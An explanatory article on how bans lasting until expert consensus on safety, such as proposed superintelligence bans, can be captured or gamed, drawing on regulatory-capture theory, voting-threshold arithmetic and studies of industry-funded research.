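# Capture and gaming of expert-consensus conditions on dangerous technologies

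## Bans that last until experts agree a technology is safe

A consensus condition is a rule that a ban on a technology stays in force until experts broadly agree that the technology is safe. It is one kind of exit condition, or requirement for ending a ban. Other kinds include a fixed expiry date and a regulator's approval. A consensus condition is unusual because the end of the ban depends on the opinion of a scientific community, which gives anyone with a stake in the ban a reason to try to influence that opinion. A company that wants to sell the technology benefits if experts agree it is safe, while an opponent who wants a permanent ban benefits if they never reach agreement.

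The best-known current example is the Statement on Superintelligence, launched in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank that has worked on large-scale risks from new technologies since 2014. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition should stay in place until there is a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control. The statement also requires "strong public buy-in".

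*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's account of the launch, lists a very mixed group of signatories. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, three of the most eminent AI researchers, signed. So did five Nobel laureates, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, evangelical leaders, Prince Harry, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon.

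In a US poll that FLI released at the same time, 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until there is scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. FLI's president, the physicist Max Tegmark, summarized this as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That doesn't follow, because a person can dislike unregulated development and still want their country to build superintelligence first, under regulation. The 64% is decent evidence that the public would accept a wait, but the poll doesn't establish how much support for *building* superintelligence would count as strong buy-in.

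### The parts of a consensus condition

A legislature would have to settle seven questions to turn the statement into law. The statement's wording covers only some of them.

| Part | Question | In the Statement on Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | What does the ban cover? | Developing superintelligence |
| Standard | How safe is safe enough? | "Safely and controllably", with no measure of either |
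| Judges | Whose opinion counts? | Scientists, field unspecified |
| Evidence | What must the judges have in front of them? | Nothing |
| Decision rule | How much agreement is enough? | "Broad" consensus |
| Trigger | Who can start a review? | Nothing |
| Default | What happens if nobody decides? | The ban stays |

The signatories' comments, which Hardin collected, show that people can sign the same sentence while holding very different views of the standard it sets. Russell described the proposal as a requirement for "adequate safety measures" and denied that it was a ban in the usual sense. Bengio wanted scientists to work out how to design systems "fundamentally incapable of harming people", whether the harm comes from misalignment (the system pursues goals its makers did not intend) or from malicious users. That is a much stricter standard, because almost no useful technology is incapable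 of harming people in malicious hands. The actor Stephen Fry thought superintelligence would "by definition" be a power that humans could neither understand nor control, and on that view no evidence could satisfy the condition.

It is also unclear which experts would have to agree. "Scientific consensus" might mean agreement among the people who build frontier AI (the most capable general systems at a given time), among academic computer scientists, or among the much smaller group who study AI safety full time. Jon Wolfsthal, a former National Security Council official who also signed, wrote that the technology must stay unreleased until "developers and their funders know" that it cannot escape human control. Read literally, his wording lets the people who stand to profit from the technology decide whether it is safe. He probably meant that developers carry the burden of proof, but anyone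 drafting a statute would have to choose one meaning.

A ban on developing a technology can prevent the tests that would show whether it is safe. A ban on selling a new drug doesn't have this problem, because the government can still let doctors test it on volunteers. But if a ban on developing superintelligence works, there is no superintelligence to test. Experts would have to reason from theory and from experiments on weaker systems, then predict whether the results carry over. The statement also requires agreement that development *will be* done safely, so experts would have to predict how companies will behave as well as judge the technology. Honest experts could easily disagree about such predictions.

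"Broad" consensus could mean a two-thirds majority or the absence of any serious dissent. A small group of holdouts could block consensus only under the second reading.

The last two parts interact, because the words "not lifted before" make the ban continue by default and the statement gives nobody the job of asking whether it is time to lift it. The ban could therefore outlast the danger without anyone choosing to keep it. The statement also makes both conditions necessary for lifting the ban, but not sufficient. Even if scientists reached consensus and the public agreed, a government could keep the ban without breaking any promise.

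These are only minor criticisms of the statement as a petition. Bannon and Rice were unlikely to agree on a voting rule, and the sentence probably had to be short for both to sign it. The gaps start to matter when someone copies the sentence into a law, because whoever fills them in will have a large say in the outcome.

### False lifting and false retention

Any exit condition can fail in two ways. *False lifting* means ending a ban on an unsafe technology. Suppose a health ministry ends its ban on a sedative after a panel declares it harmless, and the sedative then injures unborn children. *False retention* means keeping a ban on a technology that meets the safety standard. Suppose the same ministry keeps a vaccine off the market for ten years over a side effect it does not cause, and people die of the disease in the meantime.

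Both definitions depend on the facts about the technology, not on how well anyone reasoned. A careful, independent panel can therefore make either error, and a corrupt one can be right by luck, although corruption makes errors more likely.

How cautious a ban should be depends on what each error costs. Let *p* be the probability, on the available evidence, that the technology meets the standard. Let *L* be the cost of false lifting and *R* the cost of false retention up to the next review. Lifting the ban carries an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*L*, and keeping it carries an expected cost of *pR*. Lifting is the better bet only when

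*p* > *L* / (*L* + *R*).

If wrongly lifting a ban would do as much harm as wrongly keeping it, just over 50% confidence that the technology is safe is enough to justify lifting it. If wrongly lifting it would do 99 times as much harm, the judges need more than 99% confidence, and if it would do 9,999 times as much, they need more than 99.99%.

For superintelligence, the ratio could be very large. Hardin lists harms ranging from economic displacement to human extinction, and extinction is irreversible. A mistaken ban looks milder because a later panel can lift it, so the technology is only delayed. This asymmetry is the main argument for making a superintelligence ban hard to lift.

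The argument is good, but people can push it too far. The harm from false retention grows with every year the ban lasts, and lifting the ban later does not help patients who died waiting for a treatment. The asymmetry also assumes that the ban prevents the disaster. If one country holds back while another builds the same dangerous system, the first country gains little safety, and lifting its own ban adds less harm. And if *L* is effectively infinite, the formula allows the ban to be lifted only when safety is certain. No body of evidence can establish that, so a consensus condition with this standard makes the ban permanent.

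The formula also shows that agreement on safety is only partly a scientific matter. Two experts may both put the chance of safe development at 95% and still vote differently, because one thinks superintelligence would cure most diseases and the other agrees with the historian Yuval Noah Harari, another signatory, that it is "completely unnecessary". They disagree about *R*, and no experiment on AI systems would settle that. If pollsters asked experts only "is it safe?", the split would appear to be over the evidence.

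### The 2026 bills

Legislators in the United States and the United Kingdom proposed bans on superintelligence in September 2026. Neither proposal, as its backers describe it, makes expert consensus the condition for lifting the ban.

On 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI (*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders). Violators would face up to 20 years in prison.

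Under the bill described in Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the pause would end once a new federal agency is running and has established clear rules and a process for reviewing models. Companies would then submit plans to the agency before development and need its final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The pause could therefore end without a finding that advanced AI is safe. An administration could end it sooner by publishing minimal rules, or prolong it by leaving the agency understaffed. Experts would sit on an advisory board, which gives companies more reason to care about who joins that board than about what the wider field thinks.

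The ban itself has no exit condition. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry who has called for an AI agency, objected to this on the day of the announcement. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) accepted that a pause of some years might be necessary but argued that a permanent, unilateral ban, which only an act of Congress could undo, would leave the United States behind. He preferred a rule drafted by Anthony Aguirre that would let companies keep building narrow tools and systems well below the current frontier. Before building anything smarter, more general and more autonomous, a developer would have to convince "a capable independent authority", to a high degree of confidence, that its arrangements for aligning, controlling and overseeing the system are "sufficient".

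Aguirre, the executive director of FLI, which was behind the 2025 statement, has proposed an exit condition that does not require scientific consensus. His version fills several of the statement's gaps by specifying the kind of judge, placing the burden of proof on the developer, and giving the developer an obvious motive to start the review. Marcus liked the motive most, because a bar that companies can clear gives them a reason to do the safety research. But a single authority would make the decision, and a company would have to persuade only that authority. "Sufficient" also still needs a definition.

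Marcus's complaint about Congress needs a qualification, because Congress can repeal any federal ban, even one with an elaborate consensus condition, whenever it has the votes. The Sanders–Casar ban has no way to end without Congress. It is therefore "permanent" only until a majority wants otherwise, and people who want it gone would spend their money on legislators instead of scientists. Even some supporters seem to think of a ban as something that could eventually end. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, told the Associated Press that a ban would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future" (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

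The permanent part may also reach well beyond superintelligence. In *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (Reason, 2026), a hostile but specific reading of the text, Del Schlangen argues that the bill would outlaw any system with even one of six "precursor" traits. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and the sponsors' press release describes current models as able to automate such research. If Schlangen is right, the bill's disputed definitions matter more than the pause's end date, because a frontier model could still be illegal after the pause ends.

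The bill is now before the Senate as S. 5493. Cappelletti thought it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, and it will lapse if it has not passed when that Congress ends in early January 2027. Casar has already moved on to a narrower proposal. In November he told the podcast *Machine Gods* that the new Congress should take up a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He wanted the restriction to last "until we have better control on the situation", a quote Reason links to. This exit condition is vaguer than FLI's because it doesn't say who would decide whether it had been met or by what standard, and it doesn't mention scientists.

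Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the British proposal on 8 September. ControlAI, a campaign group that warns of extinction from superintelligent AI, wrote the draft with the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* lists three purposes: to prohibit the development of superintelligence in the UK, to monitor and restrict its precursors, and to start the country towards leading negotiations on an international agreement. These purposes don't include a procedure for ending the prohibition, and *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, a summary by the law firm Pinsent Masons, doesn't mention one either.

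The British bill's definition of prohibited AI does make safety relevant. As quoted by Pinsent Masons, it covers AI that can seriously damage national security through its capability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert" or otherwise defeat human authorities. A developer could argue that a reliably controllable system has no such capability and so was never illegal. That argument would not work under the Sanders–Casar definition, which also covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognition across a broad range of tasks, even if it is obedient. The British bill would also give ministers some discretion over which inputs are controlled. Under ControlAI's draft text, the *UK ASI Security Bill*, the Secretary of State must list computing power as a controlled "precursor resource" and may add other essential inputs by regulation.

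Sobel's bill has drawn more support than most backbench proposals but is still unlikely to become law, because private members' bills rarely pass without government help. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reported that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back the bill, and that the government answered that it was not the right approach. The second reading, which would have been the first full debate on the bill, was due on 13 November but probably did not happen. Six days later the Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake opened a separate debate on advanced AI, which Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, described as the first on the subject in the Commons chamber.

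## What capture means, and how a voting threshold invites it

Economists and lawyers have studied capture, in which interested parties sway the officials who regulate them, for more than fifty years. In the case of a ban, capture means that an interested party steadily influences the people or institutions that judge, so that their verdicts serve that party. Scholars disagree about how this happens and how much proof an allegation of capture requires.

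### Theories of capture

The economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. One of his examples was American oil import quotas, which he estimated cost the country $5 billion or more a year. The loss per household was too small to make a typical voter study the policy, but the refiners who gained had a strong reason to. A politician who refused them won few votes by doing so, and they could fund a more cooperative successor. Stigler concluded that industries obtain regulation by providing the two things a political party needs, votes and resources.

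Stigler's best evidence concerned the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Trucks were taking short-haul freight from the railways, and the limits were tighter in states where the average rail haul was short. Texas and Louisiana capped the load at 7,000 pounds for a truck that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railway, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one. His other test, on when states began to license occupations, gave much weaker results, with more than half of the estimated effects statistically insignificant. A fifty-year retrospective in the online magazine ProMarket accused him of overclaiming in his most famous line. The theory's usual name, "regulatory capture", never appears in his article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

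Scientists on a panel have no elections to win, so Stigler's mechanism fits a legislature better than a consensus condition. In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010), the legal scholar Wendy Wagner described a form of capture that needs no votes or favours. US agencies drafting a rule must by law consider everything anyone submits, with no limit on the amount. A well-funded party can send technical comments, memoranda and petitions for years and back them with a threat to sue. Public interest groups lack the staff to keep up and drop out. The agency then hears from only one side, and its staff are too stretched to check what that side sends.

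Wagner calls this information capture. A party wins by wearing the others down, whether or not it persuades them. Honest officials can lose this way, even to a company that never planned to manipulate anyone, because the ordinary incentives of the process produce the flood of information. A panel reviewing a ban on superintelligence would probably be very vulnerable, since the evidence would be highly technical and the companies would hold much of it.

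The law professor James Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, asked why American bank regulators so often sided with the banks in the two decades before the crash of 2007–2009, even when they meant well. He proposed that regulators are more likely to believe people they see as part of their own group, people of higher status, and people they know socially. Laboratory experiments give limited support to each of these ideas. In one, researchers gave some players "star" status after a trivia quiz, effectively at random, and other players then offered the stars more money in a bargaining game. In another, trainee officers in the Swiss army trusted members of their own platoon more, although they had been assigned to platoons at random. Kwak also describes a 2010 visit to a large bank by staff from the new federal consumer bureau. An employee of the bank's existing regulator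 told a bank executive, "No, I'm one of you," when the executive introduced himself, mistaking him for one of the visitors.

Kwak called this cultural capture, and it fits a scientific community better than bribery does, because the people who build frontier AI and the people who would judge it often trained together. But cultural capture is hard to prove. Kwak (2013), in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, admitted that the hard part of the work was telling it from "plain old ideology". Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, conceded that regulatory decisions always have more than enough causes to explain them, so nobody can easily isolate this one.

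### The Carpenter–Moss test

If capture can happen without bribes and without bad faith, anyone who dislikes a verdict can allege it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, thought that scholars and pundits were already doing so far too freely. They asked an accuser to do three things:

1. State what the public interest required, in a form that someone else could show to be wrong.
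2. Show that policy moved away from the public interest and towards the special interest.
3. Show that the interested party intended the move, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Under this test, showing that an industry benefited or had a motive isn't enough. Nearly every regulation leaves somebody better off, so inferring a law's true purpose from its effects, as Stigler recommended, will almost always turn up a beneficiary. Carpenter and Moss cite an 1892 letter in which the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president to leave the Interstate Commerce Commission alone because it would adopt the railways' view as it aged. Writers have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, but it shows only that one interested observer predicted it.

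By Stigler's account, the Civil Aeronautics Board had not let in a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Carpenter and Moss regard it as probably the American case that comes closest to capture, but even here they find the evidence that the airlines caused the policy elusive.

A consensus condition makes the public interest easier to state than usual. In a later essay for ProMarket, Carpenter suggested inferring the public interest from the statutes a legislature has passed, and a statute of this kind would keep the technology banned until it is safe. Anyone alleging capture would then have to identify which verdict the evidence supported at the time. To show that the experts' views had shifted, they would need a record of what the experts thought before the money arrived. To prove that the party caused the shift, they would need internal documents or a comparison between experts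 the party had reached and similar experts it had not.

The Carpenter–Moss test requires intent, which conflicts with Wagner's account. Under the test, a company that accidentally overwhelms a panel with information has not captured it. The intent requirement is reasonable for assigning blame but less helpful for designing a review procedure, because a panel overwhelmed by accident is just as unreliable as one overwhelmed on purpose.

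Carpenter and Moss write mostly about industry, but they accept that unions or activists can capture a regulation too. Companies may want a ban wrongly lifted or wrongly kept. Carpenter and Moss call it *corrosive capture* when firms weaken or remove a rule to cut their own costs, and a company that gets a ban lifted too early would fit that description. Stigler was more interested in firms that want a rule because it hurts their competitors, as when butter producers try to suppress margarine. A company selling an older technology could profit in the same way if a ban on its replacement were wrongly kept.

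Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture, where a regulation still does more good than harm, from strong capture, where the public would be better off if the government scrapped or completely replaced it. They expect weak capture to be common. So evidence that a company swayed some of the experts would not, on its own, show that a consensus condition is worthless.

### Gaming, honest disagreement and advocacy

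Gaming means meeting or blocking a condition by exploiting its wording or procedure, without changing the facts it was meant to track. Suppose a law lifts a ban when 90% of "published experts" call the technology safe, and a company founds a journal to publish its own engineers. If it publishes enough of them, it can reach 90% without changing any independent scientist's opinion.

A flood of submissions is harder to classify because it can be both gaming and capture. Wagner herself writes of parties "gaming the system" when they deliberately make it harder to take part. A company that does this once, to exhaust a panel before a deadline, has gamed the procedure. It has also captured the panel if it does this at every review, until the panel relies on the company's summaries because it has no time to read anything else.

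Honest disagreement arises when experts weigh the same evidence differently, or differ in how much they care about the harm of a mistaken ban. It is hard to tell whether the bank regulators were captured or honestly persuaded. They adopted the policies the banks wanted, with disastrous results. But leading economists, including several Nobel laureates, had argued for efficient markets and financial innovation, and Kwak grants that the regulators may have been genuinely persuaded. The bad outcome doesn't settle the question, because a reasonable decision can turn out badly. It would help to know whether equally qualified economists with no ties to the banks accepted the same arguments at the same rate. Even a large gap would leave some doubt, because people who already sympathize with banks may be more likely to form ties with them.

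Ordinary advocacy means openly giving the judges arguments and evidence and leaving the decision to them. Suppose a company hires a scientist because she already believes its product is safe. If she argues the company's case under its name, she is an advocate. But the company's money may also pay for her laboratory, students and time to publish, and eventually give her the standing to sit on the review panel, while an equally able sceptic leaves the field for lack of a grant. Funding has then shifted the balance of opinion in the field, even though every remaining expert is sincere.

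If the company hired her to produce that shift, this is capture, and the resulting agreement is manufactured. The capture would also be very hard to detect, because an investigator who interviewed the experts one by one would find nobody who had changed position.

### The threshold arithmetic

How much a party gains by securing experts depends on the decision rule. Suppose a law lifts a ban when a fraction *q* of a fixed list of experts says "safe". A share *a* of them are committed to "safe" and a share *b* are committed to "unsafe", meaning that no evidence likely to appear would change their verdicts. Committed experts need not be corrupt, and they may well be right. The rest, a share of 1 − *a* − *b*, are responsive experts, who follow the evidence. If a fraction *r* of the responsive experts says "safe", the total share saying "safe" is *a* + *r*(1 − *a* − *b*). Setting this equal to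 *q* gives the rate of agreement that the ban's end requires:

*r* = (*q* − *a*) / (1 − *a* − *b*).

| Committed to "safe" (*a*) | Committed to "unsafe" (*b*) | Rate needed at *q* = 0.9 | Rate needed at *q* = 0.75 | Rate needed at *q* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 90% | 75% | 60% |
| 0 | 0.05 | 94.7% | 78.9% | 63.2% |
| 0 | 0.15 | Impossible | 88.2% | 70.6% |
| 0.4 | 0 | 83.3% | 58.3% | 33.3% |
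| 0.4 | 0.05 | 90.9% | 63.6% | 36.4% |

Suppose the threshold is 90%, 5% of the listed experts are committed to opposing an end to the ban, and none are committed to supporting it. Then 94.7% of the remaining experts must agree that the technology is safe, which is demanding but possible. If committed opponents make up more than 10% of the list, the ban cannot end even if every other expert agrees that the technology is safe.

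A drafter might lower the threshold to 60% to stop such a small group from blocking. But suppose a company has secured 40% of the list and nobody is committed to "unsafe". At the old threshold, the company had to convince 83.3% of the responsive experts. At the new one, it needs only a third of them, so the ban could end while two out of three experts who follow the evidence say the technology is unsafe.

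Raising the threshold makes it harder to force the ban to end but easier to block its end. If ending the ban takes a share *q* of the experts, a party that wants to end it whatever the evidence needs that share, and a party that wants to keep it needs just over 1 − *q*. Those shares are 90% and just over 10% at a 90% threshold, and 60% and just over 40% at a 60% threshold. They always add up to about the whole list, so no threshold can make both kinds of manipulation hard.

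By the formula, in a field with no committed experts and a 90% threshold, committing 1% of the list to "unsafe" raises the required rate by about 0.9 percentage points, while committing 1% to "safe" lowers it by only about 0.1. One permanent opponent therefore offsets about nine permanent supporters. Under a simple majority rule, one opponent would offset one supporter.

All this treats experts as if they voted in isolation. *On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model* (Mobilia, Petersen and Redner, 2007) studies the opposite extreme, using a standard model in which voters hold one of two opinions and take turns copying a randomly chosen neighbour. A finite population of such voters always ends in consensus. The paper then adds "zealots", who never change their opinion. With *a* zealots for "safe", *b* for "unsafe", and every voter connected to every other, the share saying "safe" fluctuates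 around an average of *a* / (*a* + *b*), which depends only on the zealots. An average of 90% requires nine zealots for "safe" to every one for "unsafe", the same ratio as before.

When experts copy each other, a few zealots can block a consensus, because the size of the fluctuations in opinion depends on the number of zealots and hardly at all on the size of the population. For 1,000 experts with 16 zealots on each side, the formula in Mobilia and colleagues implies that the share saying "safe" will stay between roughly a third and two-thirds about 95% of the time, which makes a 90% consensus practically unreachable. If the experts voted in isolation, those 32 zealots would barely matter, raising the share of the other experts who must say "safe" from 90% to 91.3%.

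When all the zealots are on one side, they have the opposite effect. *Breaking coexistence*, a later physics paper, shows that in the standard model any fixed share of such zealots, however small, eventually converts a very large population to their view.

These models include no evidence about safety, so the voters would copy each other in the same way whether the technology were harmless or lethal. Real experts read studies as well as listening to colleagues, so they fall between the two extremes. But when a ban prevents direct tests of the technology, experts have fewer studies to read and therefore more reason to rely on each other's judgement, which gives a small committed group more influence.

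### Why a consensus condition invites capture

The general argument has three premises, each of which needs its own evidence: the condition makes expert opinion valuable, parties with large stakes will pay to change that opinion, and they can do so even if the facts stay the same.

Expert opinion is worth trying to influence only if it decides whether the ban ends. Judging its value requires the legal text and an estimate of what lifting the ban would be worth. Expert opinion would be decisive under a binding consensus condition, but not under the Sanders–Casar ban. If the end of a ban is worth $10 billion to a company, a campaign that raises the chance of lifting it by one percentage point is worth up to $100 million.

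The company may not spend the money, because lifting a ban helps every firm in the industry and each would prefer a rival to pay. That reluctance may be weaker in frontier AI, which has only a few leading developers, since Stigler conjectured that concentrated industries can invest more in political campaigns. His theory predicts little spending by the general public, whose stakes are large in total but small per person. Money to keep the ban would more likely come from competitors who profit from it, or from donors who oppose the technology for other reasons. Showing that a funder tried to influence verdicts, and wasn't only paying for research it needed anyway, would require a record of grants, contracts and internal plans.

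Buying the votes of a small panel of judges may cost little. Dal Bó (2007) showed in a mathematical model that an outsider can manipulate a committee at no cost by rewarding decisive votes differently from other votes. For example, a company could promise each member of a nine-person panel that decides by majority a fortune if her "yes" vote is decisive and a token sum if it isn't. If the fortune outweighs her dislike of a bad decision, voting "yes" is her better choice whatever the others do. All nine then vote "yes", so no single vote is decisive and the company pays only the nine token sums.

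Other models have similar results. *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying*, which mentions the expert committees of the US Food and Drug Administration, finds that bribing more members than necessary makes each vote less likely to decide the outcome, so members accept smaller bribes. Groseclose and Snyder (1996), in *Buying Supermajorities*, found that a larger coalition can also be cheaper when a rival gets the last chance to buy votes back. According to *A Capture Theory of Committees*, a briber prefers threats to payments, because it doesn't have to carry out threats against people who comply.

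Such schemes work only if the briber can observe the votes or their effect on the outcome. They are much weaker evidence about a scattered field of thousands of experts, where influence would have to work through jobs, grants and reputations over many years. A consensus of the whole field may therefore be harder to buy than a panel or the single authority that Aguirre proposed.

The premise that expert opinion can change when the evidence hasn't is the hardest to establish. A correlation between funding and opinion is weak evidence, because companies hire people who already agree with them. Better evidence would come from comparing experts who saw the same data but had different sponsors, or the same experts before and after they accepted funding. Kwak's experiments show that status and group membership affect trust, but a specialist's view on a technical question may be harder to sway than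 a player's generosity in a bargaining game. Studies of industry-funded research come closer to testing the premise.

Even if all three premises hold, they establish only that someone will try to move expert opinion and can move it somewhat. The outcome changes only if opinion crosses the threshold. If 99% of responsive experts agree that a technology is safe and the threshold is 90%, a handful of committed opponents makes no difference. If 92% agree, committed opponents making up 3% of all experts are enough to keep the ban, because 92.8% of responsive experts would then have to agree. An investigator would struggle to prove that those few opponents had decided the result, since no survey is likely to measure honest opinion to within one percentage point.

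## How a sponsor can make experts agree that a product is safe

Research that a manufacturer funds on its own product tends to favour the product. This tendency, called the funding effect, offers a way to test whether money can change expert opinion while the facts stay the same. Medical researchers have measured it most carefully. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) compared drug and device studies sponsored by manufacturers with studies that had other sponsors. The paper is the latest version of a review for Cochrane, a network that pools medical evidence. According to The Medical Republic's *More reasons to question drug-funded research*, company-sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report favourable results on whether the product worked, and 34% more likely to draw favourable conclusions. So if 50 of every 100 independent studies found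 that a drug worked, about 64 of every 100 company studies would.

The review found no difference in the reporting of harms, which matter most to a consensus condition. This is only mildly reassuring, because serious side effects are usually much rarer than benefits, so a real difference would be harder to detect. Still, the best measurements of the funding effect are about whether products work, and they provide much less evidence about whether products are safe.

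### Choosing which scientists to fund

A sponsor can bias a field before anyone runs a study by choosing whom to fund. Scientists who work on the same question often use different methods, for good reasons, and some of those methods tend to give answers the sponsor likes. The sponsor only has to fund the scientists who already use them. Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by industrial selection*, used the history of medicine and a formal model to argue that this can bias a whole community without corrupting any of its members.

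*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) retells the history of a class of heart drugs. Some researchers measured whether the drugs reduced irregular heartbeats, as a stand-in for whether they prevented heart failure, and found that they worked very well. Others later counted deaths and found that the drugs substantially increased them. Industry had funded the heartbeat studies but not the studies that counted deaths.

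The argument requires that scientists use a variety of methods and that the field reward merit, so that productive scientists get more posts and train more students. In a simplified example with invented numbers, a product is harmful. Half the laboratories in the field use a proxy method and report "safe" 80% of the time, while the other half measure harm directly and report "safe" 20% of the time. The sponsor's grants double the output of the proxy laboratories. In each new generation, posts go to former students in proportion to the number of papers their laboratories published.

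| Generation | Laboratories using the proxy | Papers using the proxy | Papers reporting "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the grants | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| First | 50% | 67% | 60% |
| Second | 67% | 80% | 68% |
| Third | 80% | 89% | 73% |
| Fourth | 89% | 94% | 76% |

In this example, three-quarters of the papers call a harmful product safe by the fourth generation, even though no scientist changes methods, hides a result or takes a bribe.

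Holman and Bruner found that independent funding, such as public grants, makes this problem worse without further restrictions. The example suggests that this happens because an agency that awards grants based on publication record would send most of its money to the laboratories that the sponsor had already enlarged.

The research a sponsor favours can also be sound. Tobacco companies supported Wilhelm Hueper, whose work convincingly linked asbestos to lung cancer, because another cause of lung cancer drew attention away from cigarettes.

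Proxies are a particular worry for a ban on superintelligence. Counting deaths eventually showed that the heart drugs were unsafe, but an effective ban prevents the equivalent test, because that test would require building a superintelligence.

### Designing studies unlikely to find harm

Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 1,000. A trial that gives it to 300 people has a 74% chance of producing no cases, while a trial with 3,000 people has a 5% chance. A company that runs the smaller trial can therefore probably report, truthfully, that nobody's liver failed. It could also stop the trial before a slow disease has time to appear, or recruit only healthy young volunteers. Sponsors can also influence results through the framing of the question, the conduct of the study, the analysis of the data and the "spin" in the write-up, according to a Cochrane list that Medical Xpress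 (2017) reproduces.

In *The problem of intransigently biased agents* (Holman and Bruner, 2015), a formal model shows what one tilted source of data can do to a community of honest scientists. It builds on a standard model in which scientists choose between two treatments. Everyone knows that the old treatment succeeds half the time. The new one succeeds slightly more often or slightly less often, and nobody knows which. Each round has three steps:

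1. Every scientist gives a fixed number of patients the treatment she currently thinks is better.
2. She shares her results with the colleagues she is connected to.
3. Everyone revises her confidence by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

An honest community often settles on the better treatment, but it can fail. An early run of bad luck may persuade everyone to abandon the new treatment, and then nobody learns anything more about it.

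Holman and Bruner then add an agent whose experiments have a different success rate from everyone else's, as they might if the studies were designed to produce a particular answer. This agent's data keep favouring the worse treatment however much honest evidence accumulates, and the community never converges on the truth. The scientists do better when they are well connected to each other. They can also protect themselves by learning whom to trust, or by ignoring results that look too improbable given what they already believe. Ignoring improbable results works best when studies are large, since a small study can produce almost any result by chance.

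This result goes further than the zealot models of opinion, where voters had no evidence and only copied each other. Here everyone else follows the evidence, and one committed expert with a laboratory is still enough to stop them from agreeing.

When a product stays on sale until experts agree it does harm, one such agent may be all the company needs. But under a consensus condition, the product stays banned until experts agree it is safe, so the company has to do more than create doubt.

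### Publishing selectively

Suppose a product is hazardous and each study has an 80% chance of detecting the hazard. The sponsor runs 20 studies, of which about 16 find the hazard and about four miss it by chance. The sponsor publishes the four and withholds the 16. Nobody has falsified anything, and a careful referee would approve each published study.

A reader who thinks those four studies are the whole record will be badly misled. If the hazard were real, all four studies would miss it only once in 625 times (0.2⁴). If the product were safe, and each study had a 95% chance of correctly reporting no harm, all four would do so 81% of the time. This result is therefore about 500 times likelier if the product is safe, and a reader who started out undecided should end up about 99.8% sure that it is. Her reasoning is sound, but she doesn't know about the other 16 studies.

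A sponsor can leave unfavourable results unpublished. From 1967 to 1971 the Sugar Research Foundation, a trade group, funded experiments on rats at the University of Birmingham under the name Project 259. The results suggested that gut bacteria help sugar to raise blood fats, and that eating sugar might be associated with higher levels of an enzyme that earlier research had linked to bladder cancer. Kearns, Apollonio and Glantz (2017), in *Sugar industry sponsorship of germ-free rodent studies linking sucrose to hyperlipidemia*, found that the foundation ended the project without publishing the results. The case is good evidence of this practice, but the findings are poor evidence about sugar because they were preliminary and came from rats.

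Weatherall and colleagues add policy makers and a propagandist to the two-treatment model. The policy makers run no experiments, start out sceptical of the new treatment and listen to some of the scientists. The propagandist, who represents this kind of sponsor, wants the policy makers to prefer the old treatment even though the new one is better. In one version, the propagandist runs experiments as an honest scientist would but publishes only those that favour the old treatment.

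The propagandist does best by splitting its data into the smallest possible studies. Say the new treatment succeeds 55% of the time and the propagandist can afford 1,000 patients. One study of all 1,000 would find more failures than successes less than once in 1,000 attempts. A thousand studies of one patient each would yield about 450 failures, which the propagandist would publish, and policy makers would never hear about the 550 successes.

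In the other version, selective sharing, the propagandist searches the independent scientists' results each round and forwards the misleading ones to the policy makers, without running or funding any experiments itself. If the new treatment works 55% of the time and each study has ten patients, about 26% of honest studies will make it look worse than the old one. Twenty scientists would thus produce about five such studies every round.

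The model treats the result as a tug of war. If *B* is a policy maker's confidence in the better treatment, then on average its value after the next round is

*B*′ = *Y*ₚ × *Y*ₛ × *B*,

where *Y*ₛ, the pull of the scientists, is always above 1 and *Y*ₚ, the pull of the propagandist, is always below 1. The two sides' evidence differs in strength. In the example above, the formulas in the paper imply that a typical honest report lifts a policy maker's confidence from 25% to about 29%, while a typical misleading one cuts it to about 15%. A policy maker who hears every study once will still get to the truth, because honest reports are more common. One who hears from half of the scientists, plus every misleading result a second time from the propagandist, will often become nearly certain of the wrong answer.

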